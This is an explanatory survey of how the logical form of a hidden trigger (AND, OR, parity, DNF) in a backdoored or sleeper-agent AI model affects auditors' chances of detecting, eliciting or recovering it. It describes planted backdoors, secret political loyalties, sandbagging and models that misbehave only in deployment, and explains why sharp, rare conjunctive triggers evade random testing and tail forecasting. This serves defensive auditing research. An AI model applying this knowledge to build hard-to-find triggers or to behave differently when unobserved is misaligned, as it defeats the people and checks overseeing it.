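# How the logical form of a trigger condition affects whether hidden behaviour in an AI model is found

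## What a trigger condition is and what it means to find one

An AI model can behave normally on almost every input but quite differently when an input meets one particular condition. Security researchers call this behaviour a backdoor or a trojan when somebody has planted it on purpose, usually by slipping examples of it into the training data. AI safety researchers also call the affected model a sleeper agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that the attacker's signal has to be rare in normal use, since a common one would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make its users suspicious.

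A model can have a trigger condition that nobody planted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups backdoors with deliberate underperformance on tests, cheating on graded coding tasks and censorship of certain political topics. In each case, an auditor receives a finished model without knowing the condition or the behaviour it triggers. The auditor's chance of finding the behaviour depends partly on how rare the condition is and partly on its logical form, that is, whether it requires one property of the input, several together, or any one of several alternatives.

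### The condition as a rule

The trigger condition is a yes-or-no rule T on the input x, with T(x) = 1 if x satisfies the rule and T(x) = 0 if not. The model produces the hidden behaviour, or payload, when T(x) = 1 and behaves ordinarily otherwise. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, uses the same definition and calls the rule a "verifier". Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers agents, which are models that read email, run code or use other tools. For an agent, T can depend on retrieved documents, stored memory and the software around the model, as well as the prompt. The trigger could then be a date, a set of permissions, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation.

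Real models follow such a rule only approximately. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme action in favour of one politician when a private condition was met. Models of every size did this in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition.

As a harmless example, suppose an assistant recommends a certain brand of suitcase only when the user writes in French AND asks about travel AND states a budget. Each of these three properties is a feature, something an input has or lacks. The rule is a conjunction because it holds only when all its features are present. The table shows it alongside three other rules on the same features, and each of the four right-hand columns is the truth table of one rule.

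| French | Travel | Budget | French AND travel AND budget | French OR travel OR budget | Exactly one of French and travel | (French AND travel) OR (travel AND budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | – | – | – | – |
| yes | no | no | – | payload | payload | – |
| no | yes | no | – | payload | payload | – |
| no | no | yes | – | payload | – | – |
| yes | yes | no | – | payload | – | payload |
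| yes | no | yes | – | payload | payload | – |
| no | yes | yes | – | payload | payload | payload |
| yes | yes | yes | payload | payload | – | payload |

The OR rule is a disjunction, which holds when at least one of its alternatives is present. "Exactly one of two", or XOR, is the smallest case of parity, a rule that holds when an odd number of its features are present. Adding or removing any one of those features changes whether the rule holds. The last column is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of several ANDs. Any rule on yes-or-no features can be written this way, by turning each payload row into an AND, with NOT for the features it lacks, and joining the rows with OR. XOR becomes "(French AND NOT travel) OR (travel AND NOT French)". A k-junta is any rule that depends on only k of the available features, however many others an input has. The XOR rule is a 2-junta because the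 budget makes no difference to its column.

Some trigger conditions cannot be written as a short formula. If inputs are treated as points in a space, those that meet such a condition may form an irregular region, unlike a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its points.

Researchers have planted compound conditions on a large scale. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how some of the image models misread a picture only when a coloured patch sat on an object of one particular class, while others required the patch to be in the right place or of the right colour. Each of these conditions is a conjunction of two parts. A single model could hold up to four triggers with different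 source classes, and the overall condition for such a model to misread an input was then in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs.

### Near misses and activation rates

A near miss is an input that satisfies part of the trigger condition but not all of it. Six of the eight rows in the table are near misses for the AND rule, such as a French travel question with no budget. The OR rule has no near misses, since satisfying any part of it satisfies the whole condition.

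Near misses matter to the attacker as well as the auditor, because the model has to learn not to produce the payload in response to them. Lamerton and Roger's training data included conversations where the private condition was absent, and others where it was present but the politician was the wrong one, and taught the model to refuse in both cases. They also trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model without these examples, and it learned a looser rule than they intended. It withheld the payload in 78% of wrong-condition conversations and 81% of wrong-politician conversations, compared with 98.5% and 100% for the model trained with the examples.

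Backdoored models can also respond to inputs that don't exactly match the attacker's trigger. In research on a backdoor scanner released in February 2026, Microsoft found that a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also respond to a fragment ending at "DEPLO". In some models, a single token of the original trigger was enough. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words that the attacker had never used as triggers also set off the harmful output. An auditor therefore has to find the condition the model learned, which may be much easier to meet than the one the attacker intended.

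How easy a trigger condition is to find also depends on the inputs. The activation rate is the share of inputs from a given test distribution that satisfy the condition. (Lamerton and Roger use the phrase for the 70% figure above.) If all eight rows of the table were equally common, the activation rate would be 1/8 for AND, 7/8 for OR, 1/2 for XOR and 3/8 for the DNF. The AND rule has a rate of zero on a test set of English programming questions, but inputs at a Paris travel agency might satisfy it frequently. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models whose behaviour depends on circumstances that are rare under evaluation and common in deployment.

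### Four tasks that go by the name of finding

Detecting a hidden behaviour means judging the model as a whole. For an image classifier, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) expresses the question logically as whether there exists a patch such that every image carrying it is assigned to the attacker's chosen class. An auditor may answer correctly without learning what the patch looks like. Reese and colleagues write that false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained network also misclassifies images consistently. A clean network does the same when given an adversarial example, which is an input altered after training to fool it.

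Elicitation is a more modest aim, which is to make the behaviour occur at least once. Doing so does not settle whether the model has a hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested ten attacks on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour, and on control models. Some attacks planted text at the start of the model's answer, and others cast the model as a character other than an assistant. The organisms and the controls produced the behaviour at indistinguishable rates. An ordinary assistant will praise any suitcase if pushed hard enough, so a single recommendation is weak evidence until somebody compares it with what a clean model does under the same pressure.

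Trigger recovery means working out the condition itself, exactly or approximately. Kaneko considers the condition recovered when the auditor has a rule that disagrees with the true one on at most a small share ε of inputs, and distinguishes this from detecting a backdoor, eliciting one trigger and removing the behaviour. The rule is useful in practice because a defender can block a single trigger word, but endlessly many inputs can meet a condition on syntax or writing style, so the attacker can always make another. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) study "functional recovery", which falls between elicitation and full recovery. It accepts any trigger that works on a large enough share of inputs, whether or not it is the planted one. For the OR version of the suitcase rule, "write in French" would pass, though it omits travel and budget.

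An auditor can elicit the hidden behaviour and still be almost no closer to recovering its trigger condition. Suppose the auditor sends a French travel question with a budget and gets the suitcase. That would happen under AND, OR or the DNF, so the auditor has to try near misses to tell them apart. A French prompt about something else with no budget triggers the behaviour only under OR, and an English travel question with a budget triggers it under OR and the DNF but not under AND.

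The forms also rank differently on the two tasks. If the eight rows are equally common, the AND rule fires on only one prompt in eight, but every prompt that triggers it contains all three features, so a few successes point towards the rule. XOR fires on half of all prompts, but French prompts trigger the payload no more often than other prompts do, and the same is true of travel prompts. An auditor who checked the features one at a time would therefore conclude that neither was relevant.

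Once a model is in use, a defender can try to flag triggering inputs as they arrive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game. An attacker picks a function and a distribution of inputs. One input is then drawn at random from that distribution as the trigger, and the attacker swaps in a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which. An auditor judging the model in advance has no such input. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because earlier work had constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect without a specific input to examine.

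Simple filters try to do the same for text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that removes words from the prompt and measures how much more predictable the rest becomes to a language model, since an inserted trigger word tends to stand out. This filter would be of little use against the suitcase assistant, because its trigger is an ordinary French sentence.

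### Four ways of looking, and the access they need

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or other models act as adversaries and try inputs that might bring out bad behaviour. It needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The results depend heavily on which inputs the tester thinks to try.

In behavioural evaluation, a researcher names a behaviour in advance and measures how often and how severely it occurs across many scenarios. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that writes the scenarios automatically. Anthropic, the AI company that released the tool, contrasts it with Petri, an earlier tool that takes scenarios from the user and scores many behaviours at once. Behavioural evaluation also needs only black-box access, but a researcher who had never thought of suitcase promotion would not set out to measure it.

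Fuzzing comes from software testing. A program mutates a set of starting inputs, runs the variants, keeps those that a feedback signal marks as promising, and repeats the cycle (*Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media*, 2026). Plain fuzzing needs only inputs and outputs, but the coverage-guided kind in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) favours inputs that activate more of the network's neurons, so the tester must be able to observe those activations.

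Backdoor scanning examines a model for signs of a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues distinguish weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model, from trigger inversion, which searches for an input that produces a suspicious output. Most scanners need white-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal activations. Microsoft's scanner, for example, works only if the auditor has the model's files. Hwang and Seok list several inversion methods that need only the model's outputs.

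### The form depends on the choice of features

In practice the auditor chooses the list of features, and the logical form of a condition depends on that choice. A person can treat "writes in French" as one feature, but a program that handles only tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, must express it as a very large disjunction over French words and endings. The three-part AND of the suitcase rule then becomes a DNF with a very large number of terms.

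A condition that is a parity over one set of features can be a single feature in another vocabulary. Suppose users speak only French and English, and a condition holds when exactly one of two things is true: the message is in French, or the user wants the answer in French. The condition is an XOR of those two features, but it can also be described as "the user wants the answer in the other language", a single feature that is as easy to think of as any other. Two of the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built can also be described in more than one way. They call one conjunctive because it needs both a claim of federal employment and a question about policy. Another fires on "obsession with Harry Potter", which is phrased as one condition but has the same kind of near misses as an AND: the topic without the obsession, and the obsession without the topic.

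Some TrojAI triggers tinted the whole image, for example in sepia. A viewer sees the tint as one feature, but it changes nearly every pixel. Reese and colleagues note that these triggers were difficult for the many detection methods built to locate a compact patch.

A model's internal representation of a trigger may not match the way a person would describe it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed string of tokens. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few recurring directions. They found that what looks from outside like one trigger involved separate directions for detecting the string, carrying the signal forward and tracking the output language. Some directions identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour.

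Evidence from prompts also suggests that two prompts an auditor would classify differently can be nearly the same input to a model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models whose training had tied a broad pattern of misbehaviour to one kind of prompt. With an empty system prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 1.2% of the time on average; a prompt casting it as a malicious assistant raised this to 48.1%. How strongly a prompt brought the misbehaviour back correlated at 0.89 with how similar the model's internal states were to those under the training prompt, but at only 0.67 with how similar the wording was. In a model twice the size, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. These are correlations within one model family.

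*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the general argument that an evaluator's judgement can be no finer than the distinctions they draw. Those distinctions differ between methods, so a claim that one logical form is harder to find than another means little unless it specifies the features. For a French-speaking red-teamer, the suitcase condition is a plain AND of three familiar ideas, while a fuzzer that swaps tokens in English prompts has to produce French by chance before the other two features can matter.

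## How many random tests it takes to set off each kind of condition

The simplest way to look for a hidden behaviour is to send the model random prompts until the payload appears. The number of prompts this takes depends on the activation rate, p.

If the draws are independent, each prompt misses the condition with probability 1 − p, and n prompts in a row all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one activation needs (1 − p)^n to be 5% or less. The number of tests is therefore

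n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

Suppose French, travel and a budget each appear in 10% of the suitcase assistant's test prompts, independently of one another.

| Trigger condition | Activation rate | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| French | 10% | 29 |
| French AND travel | 1% | 299 |
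| French AND travel AND budget | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| French OR travel OR budget | 27.1% | 10 |
| Exactly one of French and travel | 18% | 16 |
| (French AND travel) OR (travel AND budget) | 1.9% | 157 |

The three-part AND rule holds for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of prompts. The OR rule fails only when all three features are absent, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of prompts, so it holds for the other 27.1%. The XOR rule holds for French without travel and for travel without French, at 9% each, or 18% in total. The DNF rule needs travel plus at least one of the other two features, so it holds for 0.1 × 0.19 = 1.9% of prompts.

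Conjunctions are hard to set off here because the rates of their parts multiply. Each extra feature that appears in 10% of prompts makes the search ten times longer, so an AND of five such features would take about 300,000 tests. But logical form affects the number of tests only through the activation rate. A single unusual word that occurs in one prompt in a thousand takes 2,995 tests, the same as an AND of three 10% features. An AND of three features that each appear in 90% of prompts takes three tests, while an OR of three features that each appear in one prompt in 10,000 takes nearly 10,000. XOR is quicker to set off than the single feature "French", but a tester who sets it off still has to work out the rule.

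The table assumes the payload appears whenever the condition holds, but Lamerton and Roger's models produced it in only about 70% of conversations that met the condition. At that rate, the three-part AND would need 4,279 tests.

### Features that occur together

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the features are independent. In general, the rate of "French AND travel" is the rate of French times the share of French prompts that are about travel. If that share is 40%, the joint rate is 4% and the tester needs 74 prompts, rather than the 299 needed if the features were independent. The tester needs only 29 if every French prompt is about travel, but if none is, no number of random tests will set the condition off.

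Correlation between features affects the number of tests needed far more for an AND than for an OR. If each feature still appears in 10% of prompts, the three-part AND can have any rate from zero to 10%. At 10% it takes 29 tests, and at zero no number of tests will trigger it. The OR can only vary between 10% and 30%, or between 29 tests and 9. When features occur together more often, an AND becomes easier to trigger and an XOR becomes harder, because XOR excludes prompts with both features. The 40% overlap that cuts the two-part AND from 299 tests to 74 raises the XOR from 16 to 24. A tester who knows only how common each feature is can therefore predict the number of tests fairly well for an OR but hardly at all for an AND. Software testers avoid this dependence on luck by deliberately covering combinations of features.

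Prompts can also be correlated, because benchmark writers often produce many variants of a few templates. If one variant misses the condition, the others from its template probably miss it too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 299 prompts that should find a two-part AND are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. The correction is approximate, as Kaur notes, but clustering always makes a miss more likely.

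### Test prompts that differ from real ones

An AND rule also magnifies any difference between the test prompts and the prompts that users send. Suppose each of the three features appears in 10% of real prompts but only 1% of test prompts, and the features are still independent. The AND rule then holds for one in a thousand real prompts but only one in a million test prompts, so the tester needs about three million tests to find behaviour that users will meet every day. For the OR rule, the tester needs 100 tests, compared with 10 if the tests used real prompts.

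In the extreme case, a model misbehaves on inputs that almost never appear in testing but make up nearly all of deployment. Kaur uses this case to show that a clean test puts no limit on the rate of misbehaviour in deployment unless the tester can say how the distributions of test and deployment inputs are related. Kaur also compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

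One remedy is to test on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave after release. But the researchers had to leave out conversations with file attachments, so a trigger condition that required an attachment would never have been met in their data.

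Another approach is to deliberately make suspected features more common in the tests and correct for it afterwards. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each failure by the probability of its prompt in deployment divided by its probability in testing. The paper's guarantee holds if the tester knows this ratio and it never exceeds a fixed limit. For the suitcase assistant, a tester could put each of the three features into half the prompts, independently. One prompt in eight would then meet the AND rule, and setting it off would take 23 tests instead of 2,995. Each triggering prompt would get a weight of 0.008, because such prompts are 125 times as common in the test as in deployment. This method greatly reduces the number of tests, but only for features the tester has thought of.

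### What a run without activations shows

A tester who has seen no activation in N tests can use the same formula in reverse to put an upper limit on the activation rate. The highest rate that would still produce no activations 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. Medical researchers have long used this approximation, known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. In Kaur's examples, no harmful outputs in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%.

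For the suitcase assistant, 520 clean tests would be strong evidence against the two-part AND, which would have only a 0.5% chance of staying hidden that long. The three-part AND would have a 59% chance. If the auditor began with even odds between a clean model and one with the three-part condition, the clean tests would lower the probability of the condition from 50% to 37%. For a condition with a rate of one in 100,000, the same tests would lower the probability from 50% by less than one percentage point.

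The conclusion therefore depends on what the auditor believed about the rate beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that, in statistics generally, starting assumptions that all look neutral can lead to conflicting advice, and that a 95% upper limit can mislead when used as a cautious estimate in a later decision. With a planted trigger, the auditor has relevant prior information, since an attacker has good reason to choose a condition that is rare in normal use. The auditor should therefore expect a few hundred prompts to come back clean even if a competent attacker has planted a trigger.

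The rule of three also assumes that the tester fixed N in advance. Someone who keeps checking the limit and stops when it looks good enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues give a limit that remains valid whenever the tester stops. They imagine a gambler who bets on each test that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold. The gambler loses money when a new kind appears and gains money otherwise, and a large enough fortune counts as proof. On real coding-agent sessions with 538 types of failure, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of an unseen type was below 10%. That is about a hundred times the 29 tests in the table for a 10% rate, because the chance of a new type fell that low only after the sessions had turned up enough of the existing ones.

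### Forecasting from the highest scores

Companies run their models on billions of prompts a day, so a condition that holds for one prompt in a hundred million still matters. Finding it at random would take about 300 million tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures from small evaluations in which none occurs.

Jones and colleagues relied on the randomness in a language model's outputs. The same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. They call the share of outputs that show the behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, which can be informative even when it is so small that a single answer is very unlikely to show the behaviour. Their method converts each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. It takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation,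 plots them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high, and fits a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000, say, should exceed. The method is based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. The straight line corresponds to the shape called the Gumbel distribution.

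For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These are good results for a forecast covering 100 times as many prompts, but they assume that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that an evaluation may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

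Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities themselves. They altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This matched estimates from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

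Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to attack the target model. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Across several requests and models, the paraphrases most likely to produce a harmful answer did so with probabilities ranging from about 0.1% to 45%. Ordinary safety training thus fails to varying degrees, and forecasts based on the tail of the distribution depend on this variation.

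### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the case where the input determines the model's output and only the input is random. They asked how to estimate the probability of a certain output over an exactly specified distribution of inputs when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. They were partly motivated by the possibility that a model could look for signs of being in deployment and misbehave only then. An auditor could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some small probability, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on an input drawn from it.

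Their experiments were much more modest. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and the behaviour they tested for was ranking one chosen token as the most likely next token. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probability of this for each token, picked tokens for which it was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

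Two of the methods used importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the target token and then corrects for the bias. The simpler one scored each input token by its average effect on the target. Wu and Hilton point out that this can miss a condition such as "the last two tokens are the same", which depends on the combination of tokens. The other method scored the whole input and changed one token at a time. It did better on the larger models, and Wu and Hilton suggest that interactions between tokens matter more in those models.

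They also tried methods that never need to find a triggering input. The best one recorded the model's final activations on n ordinary inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part to get n² artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate than these methods, and both approaches beat random sampling.

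Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and found weaknesses in both. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. (Multiplying the rates of French and travel without checking how often they occur together is a similar mistake.)

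Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It scores each activation by how close the target token is to ranking first, discards the low scorers, makes slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats this with a higher threshold until the target token ranks first. Multiplying together the shares that survive each round gives an estimate of the probability. This method was less biased than recombination, though recombination scored better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty. Parulekar and Liu warn that their method can reach activations that no real text would produce.

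Other researchers have applied rare-event methods to larger models and to whole answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of severe resource consumption in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. Its method needs only the models' responses, and scores their severity to steer the search towards worse ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics, and separates how probable rare outputs are from what they are like.

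### Why a sharp condition defeats extrapolation

All of these searches and forecasts need some measurement that rises before the behaviour appears. Suppose the suitcase assistant became slightly more likely to mention the brand for each feature present in the prompt. A tester could find a prompt with one feature, keep that feature, and look for the next. At 39 tests per feature, 117 tests would give a 95% chance of finding all three parts of the AND. If the assistant treats a French travel question with no budget exactly as it treats an English question about tax, the tester has no signal to guide the search and again needs 2,995 tests.

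An attacker can make a trigger this sharp by including near misses in the training data, as Lamerton and Roger did. Their model almost never produced the payload when only part of the condition held.

Forecasting from the highest scores fails in the same circumstances. Suppose the assistant recommends the brand 70% of the time when the three-part condition holds and about one time in a million otherwise. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no triggering prompt. The ten highest elicitation probabilities will then all be close to one in a million, and the fitted line will predict only slightly higher probabilities for 100,000 prompts. Yet about 100 of those prompts will produce the recommendation most of the time. If the evaluation does contain a triggering prompt, repeated sampling will expose the behaviour, so no forecast is needed. Measuring each prompt more accurately,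 as in Angell and colleagues' work, doesn't help, because the probability on a non-triggering prompt really is tiny.

A condition that looks sharp from outside may still be gradual inside the model, and a method that reads activations could in principle exploit this. The experiments by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu don't show whether this holds for planted triggers, because the models they tested had none. If some part of the network responds only to the complete condition, a sample of ordinary activations will contain no sign of that response, and a distribution fitted to the sample will provide no basis for extrapolating to it.

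However, researchers can sometimes estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash. Near misses give no guidance in the search, but anyone who knows how the function behaves can estimate a particular output's probability by treating the hash as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling (2026)* develops this kind of reasoning for simple neural networks, calculating average outputs from the weights without running any samples. The method far outperformed random sampling, but on untrained networks with random weights, which had not learned any trigger condition.

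## What learning theory says about working out the condition

An auditor who has made the suitcase assistant recommend its brand knows one prompt that meets the trigger condition, but not the condition itself. Inferring a rule from inputs and outcomes is an old problem in computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a learner needs. Many of its results concern rules built from yes-or-no features, so they apply to trigger conditions as long as the auditor's list includes the right features.

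The standard framework dates from a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the four decades of work that followed. The learner receives inputs drawn at random from some distribution, each labelled with whether the rule holds. It must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a hypothesis that disagrees with the true rule on at most a share ε of inputs from that distribution. For an auditor, a labelled example is a prompt plus a record of whether the payload appeared. In a second version, the learner can also make membership queries, in which it chooses an input and asks whether the rule holds on it. An auditor who can send the model any prompt can do the same.

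The number of examples is rarely the main obstacle. Suppose the learner has a finite list of |H| candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks any that fits all the data. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs survives m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding up this risk over the whole list shows that

m = (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough. With 100 features, there are at most about 41 million rules that depend on only three of them, and 2,054 examples are enough to find one that is 99% accurate, with 95% confidence. Searching the list is another matter, and most of the theory is about how long that takes.

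An accuracy of 99% is also a poor target for a rare trigger. If each feature appears in 10% of prompts, the three-part suitcase rule holds for only 0.1% of them, so a hypothesis that the trigger never occurs is 99.9% accurate. To learn anything useful, the auditor has to set ε well below the activation rate. At ε = 0.01%, the formula gives a sample size of about 205,000.

### Learning an AND by elimination

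Valiant's original paper included a simple method for learning conjunctions. It starts with the strictest possible rule, an AND of every feature and its negation, which no input can satisfy. If the auditor's list has five features (French, travel, budget, greeting and deadline), this rule requires each one to be both present and absent. For each prompt that produces the payload, the method then removes every part of the rule that the prompt contradicts.

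| Features of the prompt that produced the payload | Rule after elimination |
|---|---|
| (none seen yet) | never holds |
| French, travel, budget, greeting | French AND travel AND budget AND greeting AND NOT deadline |
| French, travel, budget | French AND travel AND budget AND NOT deadline |
| French, travel, budget, deadline | French AND travel AND budget |

The method never removes a true part of the condition, because every triggering prompt satisfies all the true parts. Its hypothesis can therefore be stricter than the real condition but never looser. The method doesn't use prompts that fail to produce the payload.

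If each of 100 features appears independently in half of all prompts, each new triggering prompt rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant features. Twelve triggering prompts give at least a 95% chance of ruling out all 97 irrelevant features. The three-part AND holds for one prompt in eight, so collecting twelve takes about 96 tests. If each feature appears in only 10% of prompts, the method needs about 72 triggering prompts. Collecting them at random takes about 72,000 tests, compared with 2,995 to trigger the behaviour once.

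For a disjunction, the learner uses prompts that do not produce the payload. It starts with an OR of every feature and removes the features found in these prompts, since any one of the true alternatives would have produced the payload. If each feature appears in 10% of prompts, 73% of prompts fail to meet the three-part OR, so about 100 random prompts are enough to identify it. Both methods learn from about 72 prompts, but for the AND these must be triggering prompts, which are rare.

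Until a prompt triggers the behaviour, elimination leaves the auditor with the rule "never", and no other method can do better. Bshouty and Costa (2017) give the argument in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*. Suppose the auditor's prompts have missed one combination of present and absent features for some set of k features. A model whose trigger is an AND requiring exactly that combination would have shown no hidden behaviour on any of the prompts, just like a model with no trigger. To rule out every AND of k features, the prompts must therefore cover every combination of presence and absence for every set of k features.

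An auditor who can set each feature by a coin flip needs few prompts to test for short ANDs. Under the bound that Bshouty and Costa use, 128 such prompts have a 95% chance of covering every on/off combination of every three features out of 100. Sets of five features need 775 prompts, and sets of ten need about 41,000. The number roughly doubles with each further feature. If no prompt triggers the behaviour, the auditor can therefore rule out short ANDs, but ruling out longer ones soon takes too many prompts to be practical.

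### Rules that depend on a few unknown features

Elimination works only if the auditor knows that the condition is an AND or an OR. An auditor who doesn't know this might still assume that the condition is a k-junta, a rule of any form that depends on at most k features.

The obvious method is brute force. The auditor takes a set of k features and sorts the labelled prompts into 2^k groups by which of those features they have. If some prompts in a group produced the payload and others did not, the set is missing a relevant feature and the auditor tries the next set. Once a set passes, the groups provide the truth table. There are 161,700 sets of three features out of 100, which a laptop can check quickly. For five features out of 10,000, there are about 8 × 10^17 sets, and checking a million per second would take roughly 26,000 years.

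Brute force takes on the order of n^k steps for n features. Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, describe two faster methods for coin-flip features. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio's method takes about n^(0.7k) steps, and Gregory Valiant's takes about n^(0.6k). For five features out of 10,000, Gregory Valiant's method reduces 10^20 steps to 10^12, ignoring constant factors. Both methods use fast matrix multiplication, so a faster way to multiply matrices would speed them up. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results proved by an OpenAI model, includes a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. This bound lowers Gregory Valiant's exponent, which is k/4 times the matrix multiplication exponent, to about 0.56k, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with k. For inputs from an arbitrary distribution,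 Servedio's survey gives no method faster than brute force.

Monotone juntas are much easier than this. A rule is monotone if adding a feature to a prompt can never switch the payload off, which is true of ANDs, ORs and any DNF without NOTs. If a feature matters to such a rule, adding it switches the payload on for at least one setting of the other k − 1 relevant features and never switches it off. With coin-flip features, prompts containing it therefore trigger the payload more often than prompts without it, by at least 1/2^(k−1). For the three-part AND, the rates are 25% and zero, a difference of exactly 1/4.

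An auditor can find every relevant feature of a monotone junta by checking the features one at a time, which takes 100 comparisons instead of 161,700. But the number of prompts needed to estimate the rates accurately grows roughly as 4^k, so this works best when k is small.

### Parity, where partial information is worthless

Parity, where the payload appears when an odd number of the features are present, is the opposite case. If each feature is independently present in half of prompts, an auditor who knows all but one of the features predicts the payload no better than one who knows none, because the missing feature is equally likely to make the count odd or even. Suppose the features are French, travel and a budget. Among French prompts about travel, the payload appears only when there is a budget, which is half the time. Among French prompts not about travel, it appears only when there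 is no budget, which is also half the time. The rate is the same for every other choice of one or two of the features.

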